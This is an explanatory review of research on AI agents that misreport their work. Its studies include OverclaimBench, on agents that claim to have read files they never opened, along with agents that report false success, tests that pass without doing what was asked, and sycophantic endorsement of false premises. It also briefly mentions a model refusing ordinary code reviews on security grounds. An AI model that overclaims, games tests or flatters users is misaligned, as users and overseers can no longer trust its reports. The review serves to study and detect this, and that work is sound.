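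But the scoring favours a model that rarely objects. A reply to a sound question gets full marks if it doesn't try to correct the question, even if the answer is poor. A model that never objected would therefore score 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 5 = 4.48 out of 5. The formula also treats a missed false premise as no worse than a needless correction. If missing a false premise does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless correction, a method that gains as much on false premises as it loses on sound ones is better overall. That ratio is plausible for a question about cancer treatment and much less so for a trivia question. Wang and colleagues also note that false premises may be more common in medicine and law than in their general sample.

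The defence is strongest when the task can be done without correcting the error, as with search terms. It fails for a proof, where the error makes the task impossible. An accountant's request for a summary of an invoice with a wrong total is closer to the proof, because the summary will repeat the wrong figure and somebody may pay it.

The defence also doesn't apply when the model endorses the false statement. A model that returns a list of search terms without commenting on the statement has at least done what the student asked. If it also describes the statement as insightful or supported by research, it has added an incorrect judgement that the student didn't request. Training may encourage this habit because human raters like agreeable answers, but it doesn't help the student.

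The best reply to both the student and the professor would first say in one plain sentence that the statement is false, then give the search terms or papers. The professor who already knew would lose a few seconds reading that sentence. Until models do this reliably, it is safer to ask whether the statement is true in a separate request before asking for help with it.

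## File reviews reported as complete when files were not read

When a model goes along with a false statement, its reply usually doesn't show whether it skipped the check or checked but missed the error. An agent's record of tool calls is better evidence, because researchers can compare it with what the agent told the user.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on five file reviews. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unread files.

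Overclaiming, in their sense, means reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent intended or whether its conclusions are right. An agent that reads half the files and says so is not overclaiming, even if it misses something important.

### Five reviews with planted defects

In the test, called OverclaimBench, an agent gets a folder of files and has to write a one-page brief. Every task can be done, unlike in some earlier tests of false reporting, which broke a tool or removed a file so that the agent couldn't do the job.

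| Review | Task | Files | Tokens in folder | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Describe the main security risks of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | Say what to fix first in the configuration of a company's computer systems | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Release check | Decide whether payments software is ready for release | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Sprint planning | Choose a software team's next tasks from its backlog | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |
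| Proof review | Decide whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |

The defects are serious. The billing service stores full payment-card numbers and returns them to callers. In the infrastructure files, someone has switched off the response to a fraud alarm. The backlog includes a nightly backup that reports success even though its remote stage has been failing for weeks.

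Before running any agents, the researchers listed the exact lines needed to identify each defect and tested the list. A model given only the relevant files had to report the defect, and had to stop reporting it when the researchers fixed it or withheld any of those files. So a model can find every one of these defects when given the relevant files.

Nor was there too much to read. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, and the smallest window among the eight proprietary models holds 500,000 tokens. The proof review would fill 76% of it and the security audit 3.5%. (For the other four models, which anyone can download, the researchers couldn't rule out an effect of context limits.)

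The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity and xAI's Grok Build), which is how developers normally use them. The four downloadable models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each of the five reviews 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews on security grounds and so contributed 40 runs instead of 100.

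The prompts used neutral language, put no pressure on the agent to hide anything, and asked it to report how it had scoped its review. Smyth and colleagues keep the test materials private and summarise the prompts instead of printing them. Readers therefore can't judge how clearly each prompt asked the agent to read every file, which matters for deciding how much of the skipped reading was a fault.

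### Measuring what an agent read

A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line from it that appears nowhere else in the folder. A search result containing such a line was enough, but a file name alone was not. The rule is lenient because an agent may reasonably search a large folder instead of reading all of it.

This measure misses a lot of skimming because a file counts as read once the agent has touched it. Only 19.3% of runs read every unique line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. In one proof review, GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of the lines, but the run didn't count as an overclaim because it had touched every file. The 67.9% figure therefore understates how often agents left something unread.

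Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete runs into three groups, using the agent's final message and written report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched. In an *admission*, the agent discloses that the review was incomplete. In an *explicit overclaim*, the agent says it read files in full when it never touched at least one of them. In an *omission*, the agent does neither. The misleading runs are the omissions and explicit overclaims.

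To test the consistency of these verdicts, the researchers had the same model judge all 774 incomplete runs eight times. It gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were over whether a report claimed complete coverage or just did not mention the gap, so the 80.4% total is more reliable than the split between those two categories. The repeated judgments show that the model is consistent, but not that human readers would classify the reports the same way.

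### What the agents reported

In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs (52.8%), the model explicitly reported a complete review. In 213 (27.5%) it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 (19.6%) it acknowledged it. The table gives the number of runs in each group, and the last column gives the share of each model's incomplete runs that were misleading.

| Model | Touched every file | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Misleading, if incomplete |
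|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
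| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Thorough models did not reliably disclose when they had skipped files. GPT-5.6-sol touched every file about as often as Claude Opus 5, but it disclosed a gap in only 3 of its 59 incomplete runs, compared with 25 of 61 for Opus. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim, but it usually didn't mention the files it had skipped. Even Opus, which misled users least often, told the user in 36 of 100 runs that it had read files it never touched.

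Some models claimed to have read far more than they had. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full but had touched only one. Claude Fable 5 reported reading the full source of the billing service after touching 41 of its 100 files, and it missed all four defects. The billing service was the smallest of the five folders, at about 17,000 tokens.

Other claims were close to the truth, which may make them harder to catch. Claude Opus 5 wrote in a release check that it had read all 221 files, "not a sample". It had touched 175 of them and found three of the four defects. The fourth defect was in one of the 46 files it had skipped.

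A report can mislead by omission even if everything in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had not read 85 of the files. A model can compile a file without seeing its text, and few readers would have guessed from the report that any files were unread.

### Missed defects

Across all runs, agents missed 1,702 of 3,420 chances to report a planted defect, or about half. They missed 32.4% in runs where they touched every file, 42.0% where they left a gap unmentioned, and 58.2% where they explicitly overclaimed, which is about 1.8 times the rate for runs where they touched every file. The miss rate was highest, at 76.8%, in runs where they admitted a gap.

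Agents admitted skipping files more often in the proof review than in the other reviews, and its defects were generally harder to find in the full folder. This raises the miss rate for the whole group of candid agents, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are careless. The 1.8 ratio also mixes reviews of different difficulty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of skipping files.

When an agent admits that it left files unread, the user knows that more checking is needed. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread proofs as the main gap. It had missed one of the three defects, but the user knew where to send somebody next. A user who is told that the agent read everything has no reason to look again. Of the 1,702 missed defects, 993 came with a misleading report and 367 with an admission.

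Whether an agent reported a defect depended mostly on whether it had read the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read every necessary line, and 1.8% of the others. From these figures we can work out how many of the misses came from unread evidence. Let $r$ be the share of defects for which the agent had read all the evidence. Agents reported 50.2% of defects overall, so

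$$0.832\,r + 0.018\,(1-r) \approx 0.502$$

which gives $r \approx 0.60$. The other 40% of defects had evidence that the agent hadn't fully read, and agents missed nearly all of those. They account for about four-fifths of all the misses.

In the remaining fifth, the agent read the evidence and still didn't report the defect. To see how this can happen, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, adding a condition that the standard argument requires but the file lacked. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model seems to have recognised a familiar argument and written out the standard version, though the researchers offer this only as an interpretation. More coverage wouldn't have helped, since the model already had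 the whole file.

### Handing the reading to subagents

A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts and gives part of the job. Subagents seem like a natural way to handle long reviews, because several agents can divide the files among them. In the main experiment, agents could choose whether to use subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs, and GPT-5.6 never did.

To find out what difference using subagents makes, Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT models. They prompted the agent to "use subagents to carry out substantive portions of the work" in half of the reviews, and to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself" in the other half. Every agent followed its instructions.

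| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews (out of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled the user | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 (19.3%) | 12 (6.2%) |

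Requiring subagents clearly improved the reviews. It also reduced the number of users who received a misleading report from 276 to 183 out of 600, because there were fewer gaps to report. When a review was still incomplete, though, the agent hardly ever disclosed it. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose significantly among the Claude models and stayed near 100% among the GPT models. Within each family, the more capable models were no more likely to disclose gaps.

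The incomplete reviews with and without subagents aren't quite comparable, because subagents completed many reviews that would otherwise have had gaps. The remaining gaps were also smaller, at about 8% of the files with subagents and about 23% without, based on the averages in the table. Agents might overlook a small gap more easily than a large one, though in the main experiment, those that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

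A main agent's report can also be wrong about which files were read, because it draws on summaries from subagents, which may overstate what they read. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 may pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The log is therefore a safer record of which files were read than the main agent's report.

### Skipped reading and false reporting

Reading only some of the files can be good judgment. An experienced engineer with a day to decide on a release will read the code that moves money and skim the lookup tables. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 similarly read about 100 files in full, searched the rest for particular kinds of fault, and told the user which files it had read and which it had only searched. It missed two of the four defects, but it had read all four files that contained them, so the misses weren't caused by its choice of files.

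The 67.9% figure therefore measures how often agents skipped files, and only some of that skipping was a failure. In those cases, the agent could usually have read the files but did not. The files were available, they fitted in the context window (at least for the proprietary models), and opening one takes a single command.

Choosing sensibly what to read does not excuse a false report. An agent that skimmed could say so in one sentence, and agents did in 152 runs. Explicit overclaims occurred in 35.9% of all runs and are the strongest evidence here, because the agent's own tool results contradicted what it wrote.

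Omissions are more debatable. In one sprint-planning run, Gemini 3.1 Pro touched 24 of the 519 files and reported that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets" by filtering for deadlines, top priorities and recent changes. The judge called this an omission. A careful reader could infer from "filtering" that the agent hadn't opened every file, but would hardly guess that it had left 495 unread.

When an agent explicitly claims to have read files it did not read, this establishes concealment only if its working text acknowledges the unread files. Otherwise, the agent may just have written the usual sentence about scope. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but their experiment did not test this.

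These rates don't generalise to all agents' work. There are only five reviews, and the researchers designed them to require thorough reading, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They mostly used Claude Opus while developing the reviews, which may have made the test harder for Claude models. An agent that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real work, in which case the true rates would be higher.

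Other research confirms that false reports of success depend heavily on the setting. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani examined 9,876 runs of customer-service agents for cases where the agent reported success but the system showed that the action hadn't happened. These made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the customer also operates the equipment. For ordinary software work, the better evidence comes from real projects, such as the developers' conversations with coding agents analysed in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026).

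### Agents that stop searching too soon

Agents also stop early on tasks that have no list of files to work through. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long cases in which they act on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still undone, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Agents failed to finish mainly because they never found the right sequence of steps, so inability probably plays a larger part here than in OverclaimBench.

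In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this problem in web searches "illusory completion", meaning that the agent treats a question as solved although some of its conditions are unverified or false. They collected 215 questions whose answers must satisfy at least three conditions. One question is which rabbi worked for both Keneseth Israel in Philadelphia and Beth Israel in West Hartford, Connecticut.

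An agent quickly found Stephen Fuchs, who had led Beth Israel from 1997 to 2011. It then searched for a link between Fuchs and Keneseth Israel and found a page about a wedding Fuchs had officiated. It took this as proof that he had worked there and answered "Stephen Fuchs". The correct answer is Abraham Feldman, who worked in Philadelphia from 1920 to 1925 and then moved to West Hartford.

To detect such cases, Ko and colleagues had a model keep a ledger of each run. For every candidate answer $a$ and condition $C_i$, the ledger records the evidence $E(a, C_i)$ as satisfied, refuted or unknown. It separately records whether the agent affirmed the condition, denied it or never addressed it. An answer is underverified if

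$$E(a, C_i) \neq \text{satisfied} \quad \text{for at least one condition } C_i$$

Comparing the evidence with the agent's beliefs shows how each search went wrong. The agent may affirm a condition without evidence (a bare assertion) or carry on after finding evidence against it (an overlooked refutation). It may repeat searches that turn up nothing new until it gives up (stagnation), or answer without addressing one of the conditions (a premature exit). Bare assertions and premature exits are skipped checks. Stagnation is closer to inability, because the agent was trying to check.

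The most accurate agent, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, got 56.7% of the questions right, and 52.1% of its runs ended in an underverified answer. The least accurate, ASearcher, got 7.0% right, and 94.9% of its runs ended in an underverified answer. Better training changed the kind of mistake as well as the number. Tongyi had fewer premature exits than a simpler agent built on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model (33% of runs compared with 55%), but more bare assertions (20% compared with 7%).

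An underverified answer can still be right, since the agent may find the correct person without finding evidence for every condition. Correct but underverified answers reached 19.1% for Tongyi. An underverified answer is also not an overclaim as OverclaimBench defines it, because these agents answered with a name and didn't have to describe what they had verified.

The agents are open models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. In a small human check, the ledger's verdicts matched the majority view of three annotators on all 30 questions, but the sample included only short searches, with fewer than six rounds of tool calls. SeekBench, another test of search agents, provides some independent support. According to *DoGBench* (2026), a study of how well agents write documentation, SeekBench found that agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence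 in 76.5% of runs.

Ko and colleagues then tried two ways of making an agent built on gpt-oss-120b check more. In one, they added a reminder when the agent was about to answer, starting with "Wait", to check whether it had verified every condition. In the other, they showed the agent an updated list of the evidence found so far for each condition after every step.

| Version of the agent | Correct | Underverified |
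|---|---|---|
| No help | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| Reminder before answering | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| Updated list of conditions | 50.7% | 49.8% |

The reminder made the agent collect evidence for answers that were already right, but rarely led it to drop a wrong one. It also added about 27 rounds per question. With the list, the agent considered more candidates in fewer rounds than it did without help. An agent that can see "worked in Philadelphia: unknown" beside a name has a reason to try another name.

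Part of the fall in underverified answers may be circular, because gpt-oss-120b both maintained the list and later judged the evidence. The gain in accuracy is more trustworthy because it was measured against answers fixed in advance. That gain was much smaller for Tongyi, whose accuracy rose from 56.7% to 58.9% when a smaller model maintained the list.

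## Coding agents' reports of success in real projects

OverclaimBench used folders designed to require thorough reading. To find out how often agents misreport ordinary work, researchers have studied developers' own sessions with coding agents. After editing files and running commands, an agent usually writes a short summary of what it changed and what now works. Many developers read this summary instead of the code, and so does the next agent on the job.

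*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 of these work reports with the agents' records. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one "unfaithful" claim, meaning one that was false or went further than the record supported.

### Two samples of work reports

The reports come from a collection of logged sessions in public software projects, described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Developers opt in by installing a logging tool, and the collection now holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. About 69% of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code.

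Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 sessions and took one report from each where possible, which left 435 after they removed unsuitable ones. One researcher checked the claims against the conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or didn't establish what it asserted. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful. Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

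To study what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers used a separate, non-random set of 339 claims. In every case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem.

| Kind of problem | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project |
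| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when its own file listing showed ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without ruling out the others |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old version |

(A few claims belong to more than one kind.)

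Only the random sample can be used to estimate how common unfaithful reports are. The disputed claims show what users notice and agents concede. They are probably a skewed selection, because a feature that doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why it broke. Multiplying 37% by 69% therefore doesn't show that about a quarter of reports overstate success.

After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer, with one in ten lasting more than 32 minutes. These times cover only the agent's responses and tool calls. Developers also spent time reading, testing and working out that something was wrong, so the total time was higher.

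### A database fix that created no tables

One of the disputed claims shows how a report can be wrong about work the agent really did. A user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and said the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them.

The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only when challenged. The routine read the SQL instructions for creating the tables one chunk at a time and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk began with one, so the routine created no tables, even though the program now called it at the right moment.

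Yang and colleagues found 56 claims in which an agent treated a genuine edit or a narrow check as proof that something worked. In one, the agent had made the edit but only inferred its result. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and told the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

In the database case, the agent seems to have skipped a check. It was able to find the fault, since it did so once it went back to the routine, and there is no sign in the account that it had known earlier. Listing the database's tables after running the routine would have exposed the problem.

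### Problems that developers pointed out

The disputed claims came from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of what goes wrong between developers and coding agents. The study covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including those in an earlier release of SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Human annotators reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

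Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes, for example by saying that an upload or a test had succeeded when the next turn showed otherwise. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. The 22.58% is a share of the problems that developers raised, not of all sessions.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of problems, but the number of problems per user turn fell, so the trend doesn't establish that agents misreport more often than they used to. The rise in share was also not statistically significant among command-line sessions alone or code-editor sessions alone. Inaccurate self-reports made up 26.66% of problems on the command line and 20.36% in editors, and command-line sessions became more common in the later months, so this shift may explain part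 of the rise.

The agent corrected itself without prompting in only 2.99% of the cases where the conversation showed a problem being resolved. The method counts only problems that developers complained about, which lowers that figure and also leaves out every false claim that nobody noticed.

### Tests that pass but check the wrong thing

In the database case, a simple check would have caught the error. Often, though, the agent does check its work, and the work passes but is still wrong.

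Programmers check code with tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used the histories of 140 open-source projects to write 280 chains of 20 requests each. Ten agents worked through the chains, starting each request with the code they had left after the previous one. After every request, the researchers ran tests based on the ones the projects' developers had written. The agents never saw these tests or their results.

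Agents ran some kind of test before 97% of their submissions. Even so, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for the request, and in 59% of those failures, local tests had passed before submission.

The 59% means little until we know how often agents had a clean run in general. After a clean run, 8.3% of submissions were misses. The share of all submissions that followed a clean run must therefore be about

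$$\frac{0.59 \times 0.086}{0.083} \approx 0.61$$

The agent's tests passed before 61% of all submissions and 59% of those that didn't do what was asked, so a user could learn almost nothing from a pass about whether the request was done. Cuadron and Gupta's explanation is that agents "test what they wrote, not what was asked". An agent that misunderstands a request will write code and tests that share the misunderstanding, so the tests will agree with the code.

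The tests may still have been useful, since agents could have used them to fix many mistakes before submitting. The agent also wasn't always at fault. A model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it.

Tests can also pass when an agent has broken earlier work. In one chain of requests, GPT-5.6 had added three markers that programmers can place above a function to turn it into a command. The next request, made in a new conversation, was to make the markers work together. GPT-5.6 redesigned them, tested them in combination, and submitted its work after all 41 application tests passed. The markers now worked together, but two of them no longer worked alone, although the previous request had required them to.

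Unnoticed mistakes add up over a chain of requests. Agents completed about 95% of requests given one at a time on sound code. If errors were independent, we would expect $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of 20-request chains to finish without a failure, and 39% did. Another 12% ended with working code because the agent repaired the damage along the way, for a total of 51%. Telling the agent only "verification failed" after each failure, with one chance to repair it, raised the total to 59%.

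In a sample of 300 from earlier runs, at least 43 agents submitted their work as complete even though a relevant test had failed in their own output and was still failing when last mentioned. Better tests wouldn't have been enough to prevent these misses, because the agents already had evidence of a gap.

Other studies have found the same weakness in agents' own tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend software in stages. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a program that passed every test its agents had written but could at first build little more than a simple C program. Finding and adding the missing features took about another week.

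An agent given the real acceptance tests may pass them without building what was requested. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could use those tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the requested software library unused or missing. Someone still has to try the finished product the way its users will.

### Studies that found few false reports

At least one study found few false reports of success. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave agents a one-line instruction and a small project containing a proper solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. The study tested 14 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that runs it. Most configurations never claimed success after taking the shortcut in 12 attempts. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice.

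Twelve attempts are too few to rule out an occasional problem. If an agent did this on a fraction $q$ of attempts, its chance of a clean record would be $(1-q)^{12}$, which is still 5% when $q$ is about 0.22. But most of the 14 configurations had a clean record, which would be unlikely if all of them did it that often.

Parikh also compared each agent's final message with its command log in each of its 18 runs. The comparison flagged claims that tests had passed when the agent hadn't run any, destructive commands it never mentioned, and edits it barely described. Gemini CLI had such problems in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most configurations had none.

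The tasks in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) were much longer. Coding agents had to build or improve other AI agents, with up to eight hours to build one from scratch. The researchers checked 61 final reports and found nine that the agent's own records contradicted. All nine were among the 40 reports in which the agent claimed to have completed the task. In the other 21, the agent admitted partial completion or failure.

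The 50 agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on cases their builders hadn't seen, and only three scored above 50. The builders claimed completion in 23 of their reports on these agents, so at least 20 of those claims described an agent that scored 50 or less. Wang and colleagues counted only six of the 23 as unsupported, a low number given these scores, because their rule required a report to be contradicted by something the builder had done or seen, and failure on unseen cases didn't qualify.

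In another set of the benchmark's tasks, coding agents added features to existing AI agents. The researchers ran 33 of the modified agents on several cases each, and 13 agents reported at least one outcome that conflicted with their own logs or data.

### Why the rates differ so much

The studies measured different things, so their rates aren't competing estimates of a single number.

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Result |
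|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any false or unsupported claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reports | 16,118 problems raised by developers | 22.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports contradicted by the agent's records | 61 final reports | 14.8% |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Submissions that failed the request's hidden tests | 55,487 submissions | 8.6% |
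| Parikh | Shortcuts reported as finished work | 12 attempts per configuration | 0 for most |

Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one wrong claim, even if the claim was a miscount in an otherwise accurate account. Parikh looked for one deception-like pattern. An agent could behave the same way and score well on Parikh's measure but badly on Yang's. A session can also go well overall and still include a false claim. A model that rated the SWE-chat sessions from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50.

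The rate of false success reports depends heavily on the denominator. In Advani's customer-service data, agents falsely reported success in 616 runs, which is 35.6% of the 1,730 failed runs but only 6.2% of all 9,876 runs. The first figure measures how often a failing agent claims success, and the second how often a customer will encounter a false report.

Longer tasks produce longer reports, and each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. This may partly explain why Parikh's small tasks gave such low rates of false success. But length can't be the whole explanation, because AgentSWE's tasks were long and its rate was fairly low. Advani even found more false success on easier tasks, where agents declared themselves finished after little exploration. None of these studies varied length while holding everything else constant, so its effect remains uncertain.

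SWE-chat covers only public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and it may be missing sessions that developers abandoned. Tang and colleagues' method also depends on someone noticing the problem. Parikh and Wang and colleagues set their own tasks, which gave them more control but makes their results less informative about everyday work.

The 37% estimate is the most relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to trust a coding agent's report of its work, because it comes from randomly chosen sessions and doesn't depend on a complaint. It applies to open-source early adopters, and the rate may differ in private companies' projects.

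### Catching false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra and is guided by the kinds of problem found in the disputed claims. It receives a complete report and the record of the work that preceded the report. It picks out the claims that can be checked, compares each with the record and labels it faithful or unfaithful, giving its evidence and reasons.

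For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from the random sample. The published scores imply the following counts.

| Result | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |

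The main score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. For each group, precision $P$ is the share of the method's labels that are right, recall $R$ is the share of the group that it finds, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

FaithDetector's $F_1$ was 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones, for an average of 93.06%. The simple question scored 80.42%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the list of known problems and how much from making the model go through the claims one at a time.

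Unfaithful claims also tended to occur together, as errors did in *Humanity's First Exam*. About a fifth of all claims were unfaithful, and the average report had nearly six claims, yet only 37% of reports contained an unfaithful one. If unfaithful claims had been spread evenly across reports, that share would have been far higher.

One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items load as the user scrolls down. The code used a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught this mismatch, but the simple question missed it. FaithDetector can also be too strict. When an agent reported that installing some packages had created a particular file, which the installer normally does, FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file was there.

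The human labels may contain some of the same mistakes the detector makes, so its accuracy could be lower than these scores suggest. The detector also works from the record without running the software. If nobody tried the feature, it can flag a claim of success as unsupported, but it may not be able to determine whether the feature works.

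## How exam-style scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the way developers train and test models rewards guessing over admitting doubt. This could explain part of why models in the file reviews and coding sessions gave answers or reports that the evidence didn't support. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as the correct date is in autumn.

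The argument is that pre-training produces a model that makes up answers about facts it has rarely seen, and that right-or-wrong grading then discourages developers from training this habit out of it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds experiments.

Exam-style scoring explains why a model guesses when it could say "I don't know", but it does not by itself explain why an agent doesn't open a file it has access to.

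### Errors that pre-training leaves behind

The first step is a mathematical result. It says, roughly, that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

We assume that the training text contains no errors. $V$ is the set of plausible texts that are valid, and $E$ is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. We test the model by having it label texts as valid or not. Half are valid texts from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random picks from $E$. We count the model as labelling a text "valid" if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of texts in $E$.

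Call the share of wrong labels $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") and the share of the model's own output that contains errors $\text{err}$. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that fall among the texts to which the model assigns a probability above $1/|E|$. Pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small because, if the two shares differ, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

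The factor of 2 comes from comparing each mistake's weight in the test with the errors it implies in the model's output. Each text in $E$ makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. If the model wrongly labels one as valid, it must produce that text with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice that share. The model can also wrongly reject valid text. If a lot of real text falls below the cut-off, a calibrated model must put a similar share of its output there. Valid texts below the cut-off account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that output, so the rest must be errors.

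A birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has to name the birthday of someone whose date never appeared in training, and that it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It therefore gets the valid half of the test wrong, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ one half, and $\delta$ is zero because no date is above the cut-off. The bound gives

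$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 0.997$$

and the model will in fact be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 0.997.

How many facts are like this? *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, linked the answer to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, we should expect a pre-trained model to make up at least about 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and to "I don't know" answers. With $N$ training examples, a share $s$ of facts seen once and at least $m$ wrong answers to every question, they show that with at least 99% probability

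$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

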